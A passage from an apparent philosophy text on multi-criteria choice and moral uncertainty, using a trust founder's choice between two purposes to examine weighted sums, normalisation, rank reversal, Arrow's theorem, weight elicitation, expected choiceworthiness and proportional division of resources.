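Choosing by position is easier to get wrong when purposes are incomparable. Suppose an agent shuffles three purposes, H, K and H+, where H+ is better than H and K is incomparable to both. All six orders are equally likely. If she removes H because H+ is better, then takes whichever of the other two comes first, K and H+ each have a chance of one half. If she instead reads down the list, holding the first purpose and giving it up only for a better one, K has a chance of one third and H+ has a chance of two thirds.

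| Order of the list | Strike out H, then take the first | Hold the first until something better comes |
|---|---|---|
| H, K, H+ | K | H+ |
| H, H+, K | H+ | H+ |
| K, H, H+ | K | K |
| K, H+, H | K | K |
| H+, H, K | H+ | H+ |
| H+, K, H | H+ | H+ |

In the right-hand column, K wins only when it comes first, so its chance of winning falls to one third. The weaker draft of the hardship purpose can't win, but if it comes first, the better draft can replace it and K can't. The founder should therefore remove beaten candidates before she reads down the list, even though keeping what she has is a good policy once she has signed.

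A shuffled list keeps much of what made positional rules attractive. Only the draw needs witnesses, and afterward anyone with the recorded order can check the rest. California's election code requires officials to use identical opaque capsules, shake the container "vigorously", open the draw to the public, and notify the press and the parties in advance. The draw comes after almost all candidates have declared, so there is little room to exploit the order. The founder could do the same by fixing the purposes and their titles before she draws. She can't copy the rotation, which gives every candidate a turn at the top in some districts, because she has only one charter to sign and whichever purpose comes up first gets the whole charter.

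## Weighted scoring and what must not change its result

A shuffled list ignores the scores in the founder's table. If she thinks they show how far one purpose is ahead of another, she may prefer to add them up. She gives each criterion a weight, multiplies each score by its weight, and sums the results:

total = (weight on breadth × breadth score) + (weight on durability × durability score).

With a weight of 1 on each criterion, this is the plain sum, and K wins 13 to 12. If her assistant records breadth in points half as large, every breadth score doubles. H then scores 20 + 2 = 22 and K scores 8 + 9 = 17, so H wins, even though nobody has changed their opinion of either purpose.

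### A weight is a rate of exchange

H leads by 6 points of breadth and K leads by 7 points of durability. To decide between them, the founder has to know how many durability points one breadth point is worth, and the weights answer that question. H wins if a breadth point is worth more than 7/6 of a durability point. If the weights add up to 1 and w is the weight on breadth, H wins when

10w + 2(1 − w) > 4w + 9(1 − w),

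which means when w is greater than 7/13, or about 0.54.

Each of the assistant's new points was worth half an old one, so the founder should have halved the weight on breadth. Her totals would then have been 12 and 13 again.

So the founder can't get a weight just from the opinion that breadth matters more than durability. Someone can think health is more important than money without knowing what they would pay to avoid a cold. Suppose a breadth point stands for the approval of another tenth of the public, and a durability point for another ten years of usefulness. The founder then has to ask whether that approval is worth more than about twelve years of usefulness. This question is about the trust rather than "importance" in the abstract, though who should answer it is a separate question.

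### Conditions that no score can offset

Some requirements shouldn't be scored. Suppose a proposed purpose would oblige the trustees to deceive the people they help, and it scores 9 and 8. Its total of 17 beats both H and K. The founder could add honesty as a third criterion and give the proposal a zero, but high enough scores on the other two would still make up for the deceit. If she believes nothing could make up for it, honesty is a fixed condition, and she should exclude the proposal before she scores anything.

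A fixed condition excludes a candidate that falls even slightly short, whatever its other scores. If the founder requires a durability score of at least 3, H is excluded with its 2, despite its high score for breadth. With a 3, it might win. A strict cutoff makes sense for deceit but is harder to defend for durability, which nobody can estimate that precisely. A softer approach is to treat falling short of a minimum as one more criterion. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, suggest something similar for a theory of Susan Hurley's, which maximises total welfare unless this would leave someone below a minimum. They would count the number of people below the minimum as a further dimension of value. This approach would let the founder trade shortfalls against other gains, so she should use it only where she is willing to make that trade.

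Counting thresholds also can't replace scoring. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) discuss a rule that ranks things by how many thresholds they meet. Under this rule, two purposes that meet the same thresholds count as equal, even if one scores higher on every criterion.

The sum should include only criteria on which a higher score always counts in a candidate's favour. Chang doubts that every respect of value works like this, because more pleasure might unbalance a life and make it worse. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, reply with two lives that score (50, 50) and (100, 50) for pleasure and meaning. If imbalance is bad, they say, balance is a third respect in which lives can be good or bad. They suppose its score is −2 times the difference between the other two, which gives (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100). The balanced life then has the higher unweighted total, 100 to 50. If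 imbalance doesn't make a life worse in any respect, it is hard to see how it could make the life worse overall. They therefore keep Strong Pareto, the principle that if one thing is better than another in some respect and at least as good in all others, it is better overall.

The reply seems right, and it gives the founder a way to handle a dislike of lopsided purposes. She can score balance separately, or she can add the square roots of the scores, a rule Hedden and Muñoz also describe, so that gains count for less where a candidate already does well. Under the square-root rule, K wins by 5 to about 4.58. But the result still depends on the units, since doubling the breadth scores makes H win by about 5.89 to 5.83.

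### Rescaling by the range

A common way to deal with units is to normalise the scores, that is, to rescale them so that they can be added. In the version that uses the range, the lowest candidate on each criterion gets 0, the highest gets 1, and the rest fall in between:

normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Doubling the breadth scores now makes no difference, because it doubles both the top and bottom of the fraction. But with only H and K on the list, H gets (1, 0) and K gets (0, 1), so they tie. The founder learns nothing about her purposes from this tie, because any two candidates that lead on one criterion each would tie in the same way, even if one led slightly and the other by a lot.

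A third candidate breaks the tie, and the direction depends on which candidate it is.

| Third candidate | H's total | K's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | tie |
| (0, 1) | 1 + 0.125 = 1.125 | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | K |
| (3, 0) | 1 + 0.222 = 1.222 | 0.143 + 1 = 1.143 | H |

Both new candidates score lower than H and K on both criteria, so nobody would choose either of them. They affect the result only by stretching the ranges. The candidate (0, 1) stretches the breadth range from 6 points to 10, which shrinks H's lead in breadth from 1 to 0.6. K's lead in durability shrinks only from 1 to 0.875. The candidate (3, 0) shrinks K's lead more than H's. An adviser who understands the formula can therefore get the winner he wants by proposing a candidate that has no chance of winning.

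The founder should at least remove candidates that violate a fixed condition before she works out the ranges. Otherwise a purpose she would never allow could affect which of the two allowed purposes wins. Better still, she could fix the ends of each scale in advance, for example with 0 for a purpose nobody endorses and 10 for one everybody endorses. Adding a candidate then wouldn't change the existing scores. But the end points also affect how much of one criterion makes up for a loss on the other, since equal weights make the full length of one scale worth the full length of the other.

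The same trouble affects a widely used method, the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Users judge how many times better one candidate is than another on each criterion. The standard version turns these judgements into shares that add up to 1, then weights the shares and sums them. On the founder's scores, H has 10/14 of the breadth and 2/11 of the durability, for a total of 0.90, so K leads with 1.10. If a weaker draft of K is added, scoring 1 for breadth and 8 for durability, H's total falls to 0.77 and K's to 0.74, so H wins. The weak draft took a large share of the durability, where K was strong, and very little of the breadth.

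This is called rank reversal. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear drew attention to it in 1983 with an example where adding an exact copy of one option put a rival ahead of it. Defenders of the method have replied that copies sometimes do matter, for instance when part of an option's appeal is its rarity. That may be true of something like a hat, but knowledge doesn't become a worse purpose because someone drafted a poor charter for it. A later version divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the sum. The weak draft then has no effect, and K stays ahead by 1.4 to 1.22. But adding a purpose that scores 0 and 18 would raise the best durability score, which would cut K's total to 0.9 and H's to 1.11 and put H ahead.

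### Multiplying the scores

If the founder multiplies the two scores instead of adding them, H gets 20 and K gets 36. Doubling the breadth scores makes these 40 and 72, so K still wins. A change of units multiplies every candidate's product by the same number, so it can't change the order. Dividing each score by a sum or a maximum can't change the order either, for the same reason.

When scores are multiplied, the ratios between them determine the result. H has 2.5 times the breadth of K, and K has 4.5 times the durability of H. The founder uses the weights as exponents, scoring each candidate as breadth^w × durability^(1 − w), so H wins if w is greater than about 0.62.

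Multiplication has a different weakness, which is that adding the same number to every score on one criterion can change the winner. If the founder adds 10 to each durability score, H gets 10 × 12 = 120 and K gets 4 × 19 = 76, so H wins. With addition, the totals would be 22 and 23, and K would still lead by one point. Multiplying therefore makes sense only if zero means none of the quantity being measured. She can multiply if she records durability as the number of decades a purpose will stay useful, because zero decades is no time at all. If she records the year in which it will become useless, her result will depend on where the calendar begins.

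Even when a scale has a true zero, a purpose that scores 0 on one criterion gets a total of 0 however well it does on the other, so a zero works much like a failed fixed condition. Negative scores are worse, because two of them multiply to a positive number. D'Ambrosio and Hedden report a more general result, a theorem of Tsui and Weymark. If no score is negative and the units of each criterion may change independently, weighted products are the only rules that rank all candidates completely and consistently, put one candidate above another when it scores higher on every criterion, and never jump in response to tiny changes. If some scores may be negative, the only rules that meet these requirements are ones in which a single criterion overrides the rest.

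### Five changes that should make no difference

The examples so far suggest a list of invariance requirements, under which a mere change of description should not affect the result. Renaming the purposes should not matter, although it does when the choice is made by alphabetical order. Changing a criterion's units or zero point should not matter either, if these were arbitrary. Adding a candidate that loses should not change which of the others wins.

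The last requirement is that splitting a criterion must not change the result. Suppose the founder replaces breadth with two criteria, approval among donors and approval among the public, and each purpose scores the same on both as it did on breadth. With equal weights, H gets 10 + 10 + 2 = 22 and K gets 4 + 4 + 9 = 17. These are the totals she got by doubling the units, and H wins again. Multiplying the scores also now favors H, with 200 to K's 144. She can prevent this by dividing the old weight between the two new criteria, but only if she notices that they are parts of one thing.

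It isn't always obvious whether a criterion should count once or twice. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) takes an example from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Copernicus's astronomy used more economical mathematics than Ptolemy's, but predicting a planet's position took as much labour. "Simplicity" could therefore mean either mathematical economy or ease of computation. Splitting it into these two criteria removes the ambiguity, but leaves the question of whether simplicity should now count twice.

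| Change | Weighted sum | Sum normalised by range | Weighted product | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the candidates | same result | same result | same result | same result |
| Change one criterion's units | can change, unless the weight is adjusted | same result | same result | same result |
| Move one criterion's zero point | same result | same result | can change | same result |
| Add a losing candidate | same result | can change | same result | same result |
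| Count one criterion twice | can change, unless the weight is divided | can change, unless the weight is divided | can change, unless the weight is divided | same result |

Dominance, in the last column, ranks one candidate above another only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. It passes every test, but it does not rank H and K against each other.

### Arrow's theorem for criteria

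It is natural to hope that some cleverer formula would pass all the tests and still rank every pair. A theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 rules out most of what one might hope for. Arrow was writing about societies that combine their members' preferences, but Okasha points out that the problem has the same form if criteria take the place of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out his conditions, which in the founder's case become:

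- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule can handle any combination of rankings by the criteria.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every criterion ranks one purpose above another, so does the rule.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How the rule ranks two purposes depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- *Non-dictatorship.* No single criterion always gets its way.

Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule that produces a complete and transitive ranking from the criteria's rankings alone can meet all four conditions. Unlike the symmetry result for positional rules, the theorem doesn't assume that the criteria are treated equally, so weighting them unequally doesn't avoid it.

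For two criteria the proof is short. Let G be a third purpose.

1. Breadth ranks H above K, and durability ranks K above H. Suppose the rule puts H first.
2. Now let breadth rank the three purposes H, K, G, and let durability rank them K, G, H. By independence H still beats K. K beats G because both criteria agree. So H beats G, although durability ranks G above H.
3. Breadth has therefore overruled durability on H and G as well. The same argument with the letters changed extends this to every pair, so breadth is a dictator.
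4. If the rule puts K first in step 1, durability is the dictator instead.
5. Suppose the rule makes H and K tie. In step 2, H then ties with K, which beats G, so H beats G. But let breadth rank them H, G, K and durability G, K, H. Both criteria now put G above K, which ties with H, so G beats H. Yet each criterion ranks H and G exactly as before, and independence says the result can't have changed.

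The founder may object that she has scores and not just rankings. Sen showed how to test whether this helps, by identifying which changes to the numbers leave the facts the same and requiring the rule to give the same ranking after any such change. Suppose the unit and zero point of each criterion are arbitrary. Then breadth scores of 10 and 4 can become 10 and 9, just as temperatures can be converted from one scale to another. H and K would now be (10, 2) and (9, 9), and the rule would have to rank them as it did before. Changing the unit and zero point can turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order. So when comparing two candidates, the rule can use only their order on each criterion, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

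The scores help only if they mean more than this.

| What the scores mean | Rules that meet Arrow's other conditions |
|---|---|
| Only the order on each criterion matters | none |
| Gaps matter, but each criterion has its own arbitrary unit and zero | none |
| Gaps on different criteria are comparable, and zeros are arbitrary | weighted sums, among others |
| Zeros are real, no score is negative, and each criterion has its own arbitrary unit | weighted products |

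The third row is Sen's result. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers later singled out the sum by adding further conditions, one of which is that the rule must treat everyone alike. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this is reasonable for people but not for criteria, since fairness doesn't require us to give durability the same say as breadth. (*Multidimensional welfare aggregation* finds a similar dependence on comparability when each person's welfare has several dimensions of its own.)

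A founder who escapes Arrow's theorem has many rules to choose from, and they give different results. Okasha notes that Kuhn originally raised this problem about science, arguing that there was no *unique* algorithm for choosing between theories because scientists could reasonably weight accuracy, simplicity and other virtues differently. Arrow's theorem raises the worse possibility that no acceptable algorithm exists at all. Richer information removes that possibility but brings back Kuhn's problem. For the founder, a weight of 0.5 on breadth selects K and a weight of 0.6 selects H, and both weights are consistent with the theorems.

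Sometimes the subject matter narrows the choice. In Okasha's example, a Bayesian multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence given that theory. These probabilities have a fixed scale, and Bayesians have arguments for multiplying them. The founder has no comparable theory of trusts.

### Ways around the theorem

Michael Morreau rejects the first of Arrow's conditions. Okasha (2015) explains in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* that Morreau thinks if one theory is simpler than another, it could not have been otherwise. If so, the rule needn't handle the opposite ranking. The founder might likewise say that she has one table and doesn't need a rule for any other.

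Hedden and Nebel reply that people may not know in advance how the candidates compare, so they want a rule that works whatever they find. They also use a method due to Kevin Roberts, which recovers impossibility results from a single set of facts. The method assumes that the ranking depends only on the scores, and that the candidates are so varied that, for any three combinations of scores, some three candidates have them. A table with two purposes has far too little variety for this. Neither Arrow's theorem nor Roberts's method therefore shows that the founder can't rank H and K. They do limit what she can expect from a general formula, which matters if she wants to use the same formula for whatever purposes people propose next.

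Jacob Stegenga objects to the other way out because he thinks scientists can rarely compare gains on different criteria, and so will rarely have the richer information it requires. Okasha largely agrees, but he corrects the claim that the criteria would have to share a scale. If each criterion has a true zero and no scores are negative, it is enough to compare percentage changes, such as whether a theory gains a larger percentage in simplicity than it loses in fit.

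*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes avoiding the impossibility by grading, and Boyer-Kassem (2026) returns to the idea in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. The founder might grade H "excellent" for breadth and "poor" for durability, and K "fair" for breadth and "excellent" for durability. She could then choose K because its worst grade is higher. But this works only if "poor" durability is as bad as "poor" breadth. Using the same grades for both criteria therefore requires a comparison between them, which the numbers did not provide and someone still has to make.

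The difficulty grows if the criteria have different kinds of scale. A survey can count how many people endorse a purpose, but perhaps the founder can only put purposes in order of durability. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures. If scores on different kinds of scale aren't comparable, a rule that meets conditions like Arrow's and never jumps in response to tiny changes must ignore all but one group of criteria, even as tie-breakers. A rule that is allowed to jump might rank by breadth and use durability only to break ties, but then H would win even if it led in breadth by a hundredth of a point. Hedden and Nebel find such priorities too extreme for many uses.

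They prefer to blame the invariance requirements, which they think rest on too restrictive a view of measurement. One way to see this is to treat a weight as a rate of exchange. A weight of "7/6 of a durability point for each breadth point" has units, as a price does, so it ought to change when the units change. A requirement that holds the weight fixed while rescaling the scores therefore repeats the shopkeeper's mistake. This seems a good defence of weighted sums against the complaint about units. But it doesn't settle what the founder's rate should be, and it is of little use if durability can only be ranked, since there would be no durability points to exchange.

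### Scoring over every weight

If the founder can't settle on a weight, she can compare the candidates under all of them. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call a comparison determinately true if it holds on every admissible way of combining the criteria. If all weighted sums that give some weight to each criterion are admissible, then one candidate is determinately better than another exactly when it dominates the other. A candidate that is behind on some criterion loses once that criterion has nearly all the weight.

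Neither H nor K is determinately better. If H+, the improved draft of H, scores 10 and 2.5, it beats H under every admissible weight but beats K only when the weight on breadth is above 0.52. The small-improvement argument has the same pattern, and each weight corresponds to one of Broome's sharpenings.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that ordinary comparisons are as incomplete as dominance alone would imply, and the founder can use more than dominance. If she is sure that a breadth point is worth at least one and a half durability points, H scores highest under every weighting she has not ruled out.

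She must be careful if a criterion fails to rank some candidates. It is tempting to say that one option beats another if it is better in some respect and not worse in any. Hedden and Muñoz show that this leads in a circle. Suppose a life as a professor can be slightly better or slightly worse, and neither version is comparable with a life as a journalist. Three options give three people these lives:

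| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | journalist | better professor | professor |
| Second person | professor | journalist | better professor |
| Third person | better professor | professor | journalist |

A is better than B for the third person and not worse for anyone. Likewise, B beats C because of the first person, and C beats A because of the second. Dominance avoids this circle because it requires the winner to be *at least as good* in every respect, and a professor's life is not at least as good as a journalist's if the two are incomparable.

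Trying every weight can also miss a compromise. Suppose a purpose M scores 6 and 5. Neither H nor K dominates it, but it never wins a weighted sum, because its total is at most 6 and the better of H and K always totals at least 6.3. With weighted products, M wins when the weight on breadth is between about 0.59 and 0.64. So a founder who tries every weight but uses only sums has still made a choice that rules out M.

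K wins the sum for every weight on breadth from 0 up to 7/13, which is 54% of the possible weights, and H wins for the other 46%. If the founder chose K because more weights favour it, she would be assuming that she should spread her attention evenly over the weights. But an even spread over one quantity is uneven over another.

| What the founder spreads evenly | Share in which H wins |
|---|---|
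| The weight on breadth, from 0 to 1 | 46% |
| The same weight, after doubling the breadth scores | 63% |
| Three weights that add up to 1, with breadth counted twice | 71% |
| The worth of a breadth point in durability points, from ½ to 2 | 56% |
| The worth of a durability point in breadth points, from ½ to 2 | 24% |

The last two rows cover the same rates of exchange. If a breadth point is worth between half and two durability points, then a durability point is worth between half and two breadth points. But an even spread favours H when she describes the rates one way and K when she describes them the other way. To prefer one description, she would need a reason to give some rates more attention than others, and that is already an opinion about the weights.

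The crossover doesn't depend on any spread. The founder can ask her donors whether the approval of another tenth of the public is worth more than about twelve years of usefulness, and the question means the same thing whatever units her assistant uses.

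## Where the weights come from

The founder's choice now depends on whether a breadth point is worth more than 7/6 of a durability point. She could ask people, weight the criteria equally, or derive a weight from her doubts about ethics. She could also divide the money so that she needs no weight, or decide the weight herself.

### Asking people

Decision analysts often obtain weights by *swing weighting*, which Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards describe in *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986). The founder would proceed as follows:

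1. She imagines a purpose that scores 0 on both criteria.
2. She asks which criterion she would rather raise from 0 to 10, and gives that rise, or "swing", 100 points.
3. She gives the other swing points in proportion to its value.
4. She divides each figure by the length of the swing to get a weight per point.

Suppose she gives durability 100 and breadth 80. A durability point then has a weight of 10 and a breadth point a weight of 8, so K wins by 122 to 100.

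The method's main advantage is that she compares definite gains instead of judging "importance". But if she uses only the range that her two purposes cover, the imaginary purpose scores 4 for breadth and 2 for durability. Raising its breadth to 10 gives it H's scores, and raising its durability to 9 gives it K's. Asking which swing is worth more is then the same as asking which purpose is better, which she couldn't answer. With the wider scale, she answers a different question, which she may find easier.

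People's answers also depend on how the analyst asks. A shorter swing should get fewer points, but Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) that people adjust too little when the range changes. If the founder's breadth scale ran from 4 to 10, she should lower her 80 points to 48. If she still said 80, each point on that scale would get a weight of 13.3, and H would win by about 153 to 143.

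In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic (1988) described two road-safety programmes, one with 500 expected casualties a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other with 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% took the expensive one. Other people saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the expensive programme. People seem to favour the criterion they consider most important when they choose directly, and to think about how much of one criterion they would trade for the other when they fill in a number.

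If the founder gets the same answer from several methods, she probably already had a view that the questions brought out. If her answers fall on both sides of 7/6, the choice of question determines the purpose. If she asks donors, someone must also choose how to combine their answers. For example, if three donors would put weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 on breadth, the average is 0.53, which selects K, but the median is 0.6, which selects H.

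### Equal weights

The founder might avoid these difficulties by weighting the criteria equally. The best-known evidence for equal weights comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compares several ways of predicting an outcome from a set of measurements. One task was to predict the grades of 90 graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each, including test scores and peer ratings. Some predictions came from human judges and others from weighted sums, with weights that were random in size, equal, or fitted to past cases by regression. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 would be perfect.

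| Outcome | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Neurosis or psychosis in patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights beat the judges in all three of these tasks and beat the fitted weights in two. Even random weights beat the judges, as long as each measurement counted in the right direction.

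Once the students' grades came in, Dawes could show that equal weights had predicted them well. No such result will ever show that breadth and durability deserved equal weight. The founder could try to predict a later result, such as the trustees' satisfaction in fifty years, but she would then be treating their satisfaction as the measure of a good purpose, and she would have to defend that choice.

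There is also a statistical reason why the finding doesn't carry over. Weights matter little when the measurements tend to agree, as a student's test scores and earlier grades usually do. Suppose one formula counts the first of two criteria twice as heavily as the second, and another does the reverse. If the criteria are on a common scale and have a correlation of 0.5, the totals from the two formulas have a correlation of 0.93. If the criteria have a correlation of −0.8, the totals have a correlation of 0. The founder is in the second position because, once she has struck out every purpose that another one dominates, any remaining purpose that does better on one of her two criteria must do worse on the other.

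Equal weighting also depends on the scale used for the scores. Dawes put his measurements on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. With only two purposes on the list, this makes H and K tie, as rescaling by the range did.

Dawes also discussed a case where the weights couldn't be checked against any outcome. In the 1970s, Denver was divided over new ammunition for its police. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had experts score bullets for stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, then weighted the three equally, and the city accepted the top-scoring bullet. It had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to cause injury, so the city could prefer it on those two counts without any weights. Equal weights were a sensible way to end the dispute over the new bullets, since each side could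 see that the formula didn't favour the other, but they showed only that the sides had agreed to a compromise.

### Weighting theories by their probability

The founder may instead think that one purpose really is better but not know which. She could then treat the candidates as the recommendations of rival moral theories and weight each theory by how probable she thinks it is (her credence in it).

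The most widely discussed rule of this kind is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*. A theory's choiceworthiness score for an option represents how strong the reasons for choosing that option are, according to the theory. The expected choiceworthiness of option A is

EC(A) = (credence in T₁ × score of A on T₁) + (credence in T₂ × score of A on T₂) + …

Suppose the founder has 60% credence in a theory on which H is better by 10 units and 40% in one on which K is better by 20. H gains 0.6 × 10 = 6 from the first theory and K gains 0.4 × 20 = 8 from the second, so the rule favors K. Her credences serve as the weights, so she doesn't have to invent any. The rule treats moral uncertainty just as standard decision theory treats uncertainty about facts.

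But each theory has its own unit, which causes the same problem as with breadth and durability points. If she doubles the size of the second theory's unit, K's gain falls to 4 and H wins. Her credences don't settle which unit is right, because they measure how likely each theory is, not how much is at stake if it is true.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, illustrate the problem with two forms of utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism measures an outcome by the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism by the average. Suppose a policy would quadruple a population of one billion and halve its average well-being from 1 to 0.5. The total rises by one billion units and the average falls by half a unit. If the two units count equally, the total view has two billion times as much at stake, and even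 someone almost certain of the average view must follow the total view. If she instead matches the theories in a world with an enormous population, the average view determines almost every real decision.

### Giving each theory an equal say

Their solution is to put all theories on a common scale so that theories with equal credence have equal influence on decisions. The obvious way to do this is to give every theory the same range from best option to worst, but that doesn't equalize their influence. They describe a woman with 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. The second theory puts nearly every option at the top or bottom of its scale. Equal ranges would therefore make telling a lie as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people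 to lives of agony is on the first, and she would have to tell the truth to a murderer looking for her family.

They propose making the *variance* equal instead. Variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean, so it depends on every option and not just the two extremes. One of their arguments is geometrical:

1. Treat a theory's scores for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space.
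2. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice. These uniform theories form a straight line.
3. A theory's influence is therefore its distance from that line.
4. The nearest point on the line has the theory's mean score in every coordinate, so the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences from the mean. For a fixed number of options, this is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.
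5. So theories have equal influence when their variances are equal.

Step 4 assumes ordinary straight-line distance. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that if distance means the largest difference on any single coordinate, the same argument supports equal ranges. If distance means the sum of the differences, the argument supports a third method. Their other argument, based on voting power, requires that every theory benefit equally, by its own standard, from a tiny increase in its credence. This also leads to equal variance. But if we count only how often the increase changes the decision, not how much is at stake each time, the argument leads to yet another method. They prefer variance because it follows from the most natural version of both arguments, but they call the conclusion tentative. These arguments make the choice of scale less arbitrary, though it is not a mistake to measure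 distance differently.

The method also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the founder has 45% credence in the first of two theories and 55% in the second, which score four purposes like this:

| Purpose | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| H | 10 | 5 |
| A weaker hardship purpose | 10 | 0 |
| K | 0 | 10 |
| A weaker knowledge purpose | 0 | 5 |

The standard deviations are 5 and 3.54. After she divides by them and applies her credences, H leads K by 1.68 to 1.56. She then adds exact copies of H and the weaker knowledge purpose. The first theory's standard deviation doesn't change, but the second's falls to 2.89 because two more of its scores are at the mean. Adding these copies, including the copy of H, puts K ahead by 1.91 to 1.85.

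*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) raises this problem of duplicates and gives an example in which the method makes a person do worse by every theory she takes seriously. In a version of the example with the founder, she is evenly divided between two theories and expects news that will raise one of them to 60%. She will then choose between the purpose that the favoured theory recommends, worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both. With two options, equal variance gives both theories the same stakes, so she follows the one with 60% and rejects the compromise. Whichever theory is true, the news has a 60% chance of favouring it, so her policy has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory, compared with 4 if she always took the compromise.

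Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord can reply that they prefer to equalise variance across every choice a person might face, rather than within a single choice, weighting each possible choice by how probable she would have thought it before she had any evidence. A theory can then treat some choices as more important than others. Gustafsson objects that what she should do now shouldn't depend on probabilities she started with long ago, and he endorses a complaint that this way of weighting the options has no independent motivation. The founder would also have trouble saying what those probabilities were. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked with the three on the question, concedes that the search for a principled scale failed "in a certain sense".

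Even a perfect scale would help the founder only if there is a ranking for her to be uncertain about. A 60% credence that H is better is 60% confidence that this claim is true. If H and K are incomparable or on a par, neither is better, and a founder who knows this should give a credence of 0 to both claims, which leaves her with no credences to use as weights. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest, more speculatively, that their method might also combine incommensurable values, such as well-being and the environment, by giving each equal consideration. That may be useful to a government that has to decide, but the weights would again be equal weights, on a different scale, and no longer probabilities.

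### Dividing the resources

Some philosophers use credences to divide resources. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, considers a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. He thinks she should give 60% of her money to the first and 40% to the second.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness usually gives a different answer. Suppose each theory counts a dollar to its own cause as worth five to the other, and the theories share a unit. If she gives h% to health, her expected score is

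0.6 × (100 + 4h) + 0.4 × (500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h,

which is highest when she gives everything to health.

Lloyd argues for division by comparing moral uncertainty with scarcity. With unlimited money, the donor could fund both causes fully and wouldn't need to know which theory was true. Societies deal with scarcity by assigning property and letting people trade. He therefore imagines an agent for each theory. Each agent owns a share of the donor's resources equal to the donor's credence in that theory, and can make contracts with the others. The appropriate act is whatever results from their spending and trading. This needs no common unit, because two people can agree on a trade without comparing how much each of them gains.

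The trading matters when goals conflict. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor who is evenly divided between a theory on which she should increase births and one on which she should prevent them. If she splits her money between fertility treatment and contraception, the two halves cancel out. They suppose that on each theory, giving everything to its own cause scores 10, giving everything to the opposing cause scores −10, and giving everything to malaria nets scores 3. The split is then worth 0 on both theories and the nets are worth 3, so the two agents would agree to buy nets. (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, also treat the decision as a bargain between parts of the agent committed to different theories.)

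The comparison with property is weaker on fairness. People can be entitled to a share of what a society has, but nobody wrongs a theory by giving it less. Lloyd also accepts that his rule ignores whether more is at stake on one theory than on another. If the founder moved her 40% credence to a version of the second theory on which everything mattered a hundred times more, the shares wouldn't change. He replies that comparing stakes across theories is meaningless. If he is right, the objection fails and so does expected choiceworthiness, but many philosophers think that at least some of these comparisons make sense.

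Dividing in proportion may also be just a habit. Lloyd mentions that investors often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds if their provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund, and four-fifths into stocks if it offers four stock funds and one bond fund. He considers this irrational, but he still holds his intuition about moral theories after reflecting on it. The founder would make the investors' mistake if she had no credences and gave every purpose on her list an equal share. Adding hardship purposes to the list would then raise hardship's share of the money, just as extra slips raised its chance in a draw.

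A charter that assigned 60% of the income to hardship and 40% to knowledge would be a third candidate, and it might be a good one if both parts could work with their share of the money. It would be less useful if 40% paid for only half a laboratory. Kate, who was choosing a career, couldn't spend 60% of her life as a surgeon and the rest as a concert pianist and expect to be good at either.

When an option can't be divided, Lloyd uses a lottery to choose which theory decides, with each theory's chance equal to the credence in it. The agents representing the theories may still make contracts before the draw. Suppose the founder has 50% credence in a theory on which only breadth matters and 50% in one on which only durability matters. A draw between H and K has an expected breadth of 7 and an expected durability of 5.5, so both agents would reject M, a compromise that scores 6 for breadth and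 5 for durability. Both would accept a compromise that scored 8 and 6.

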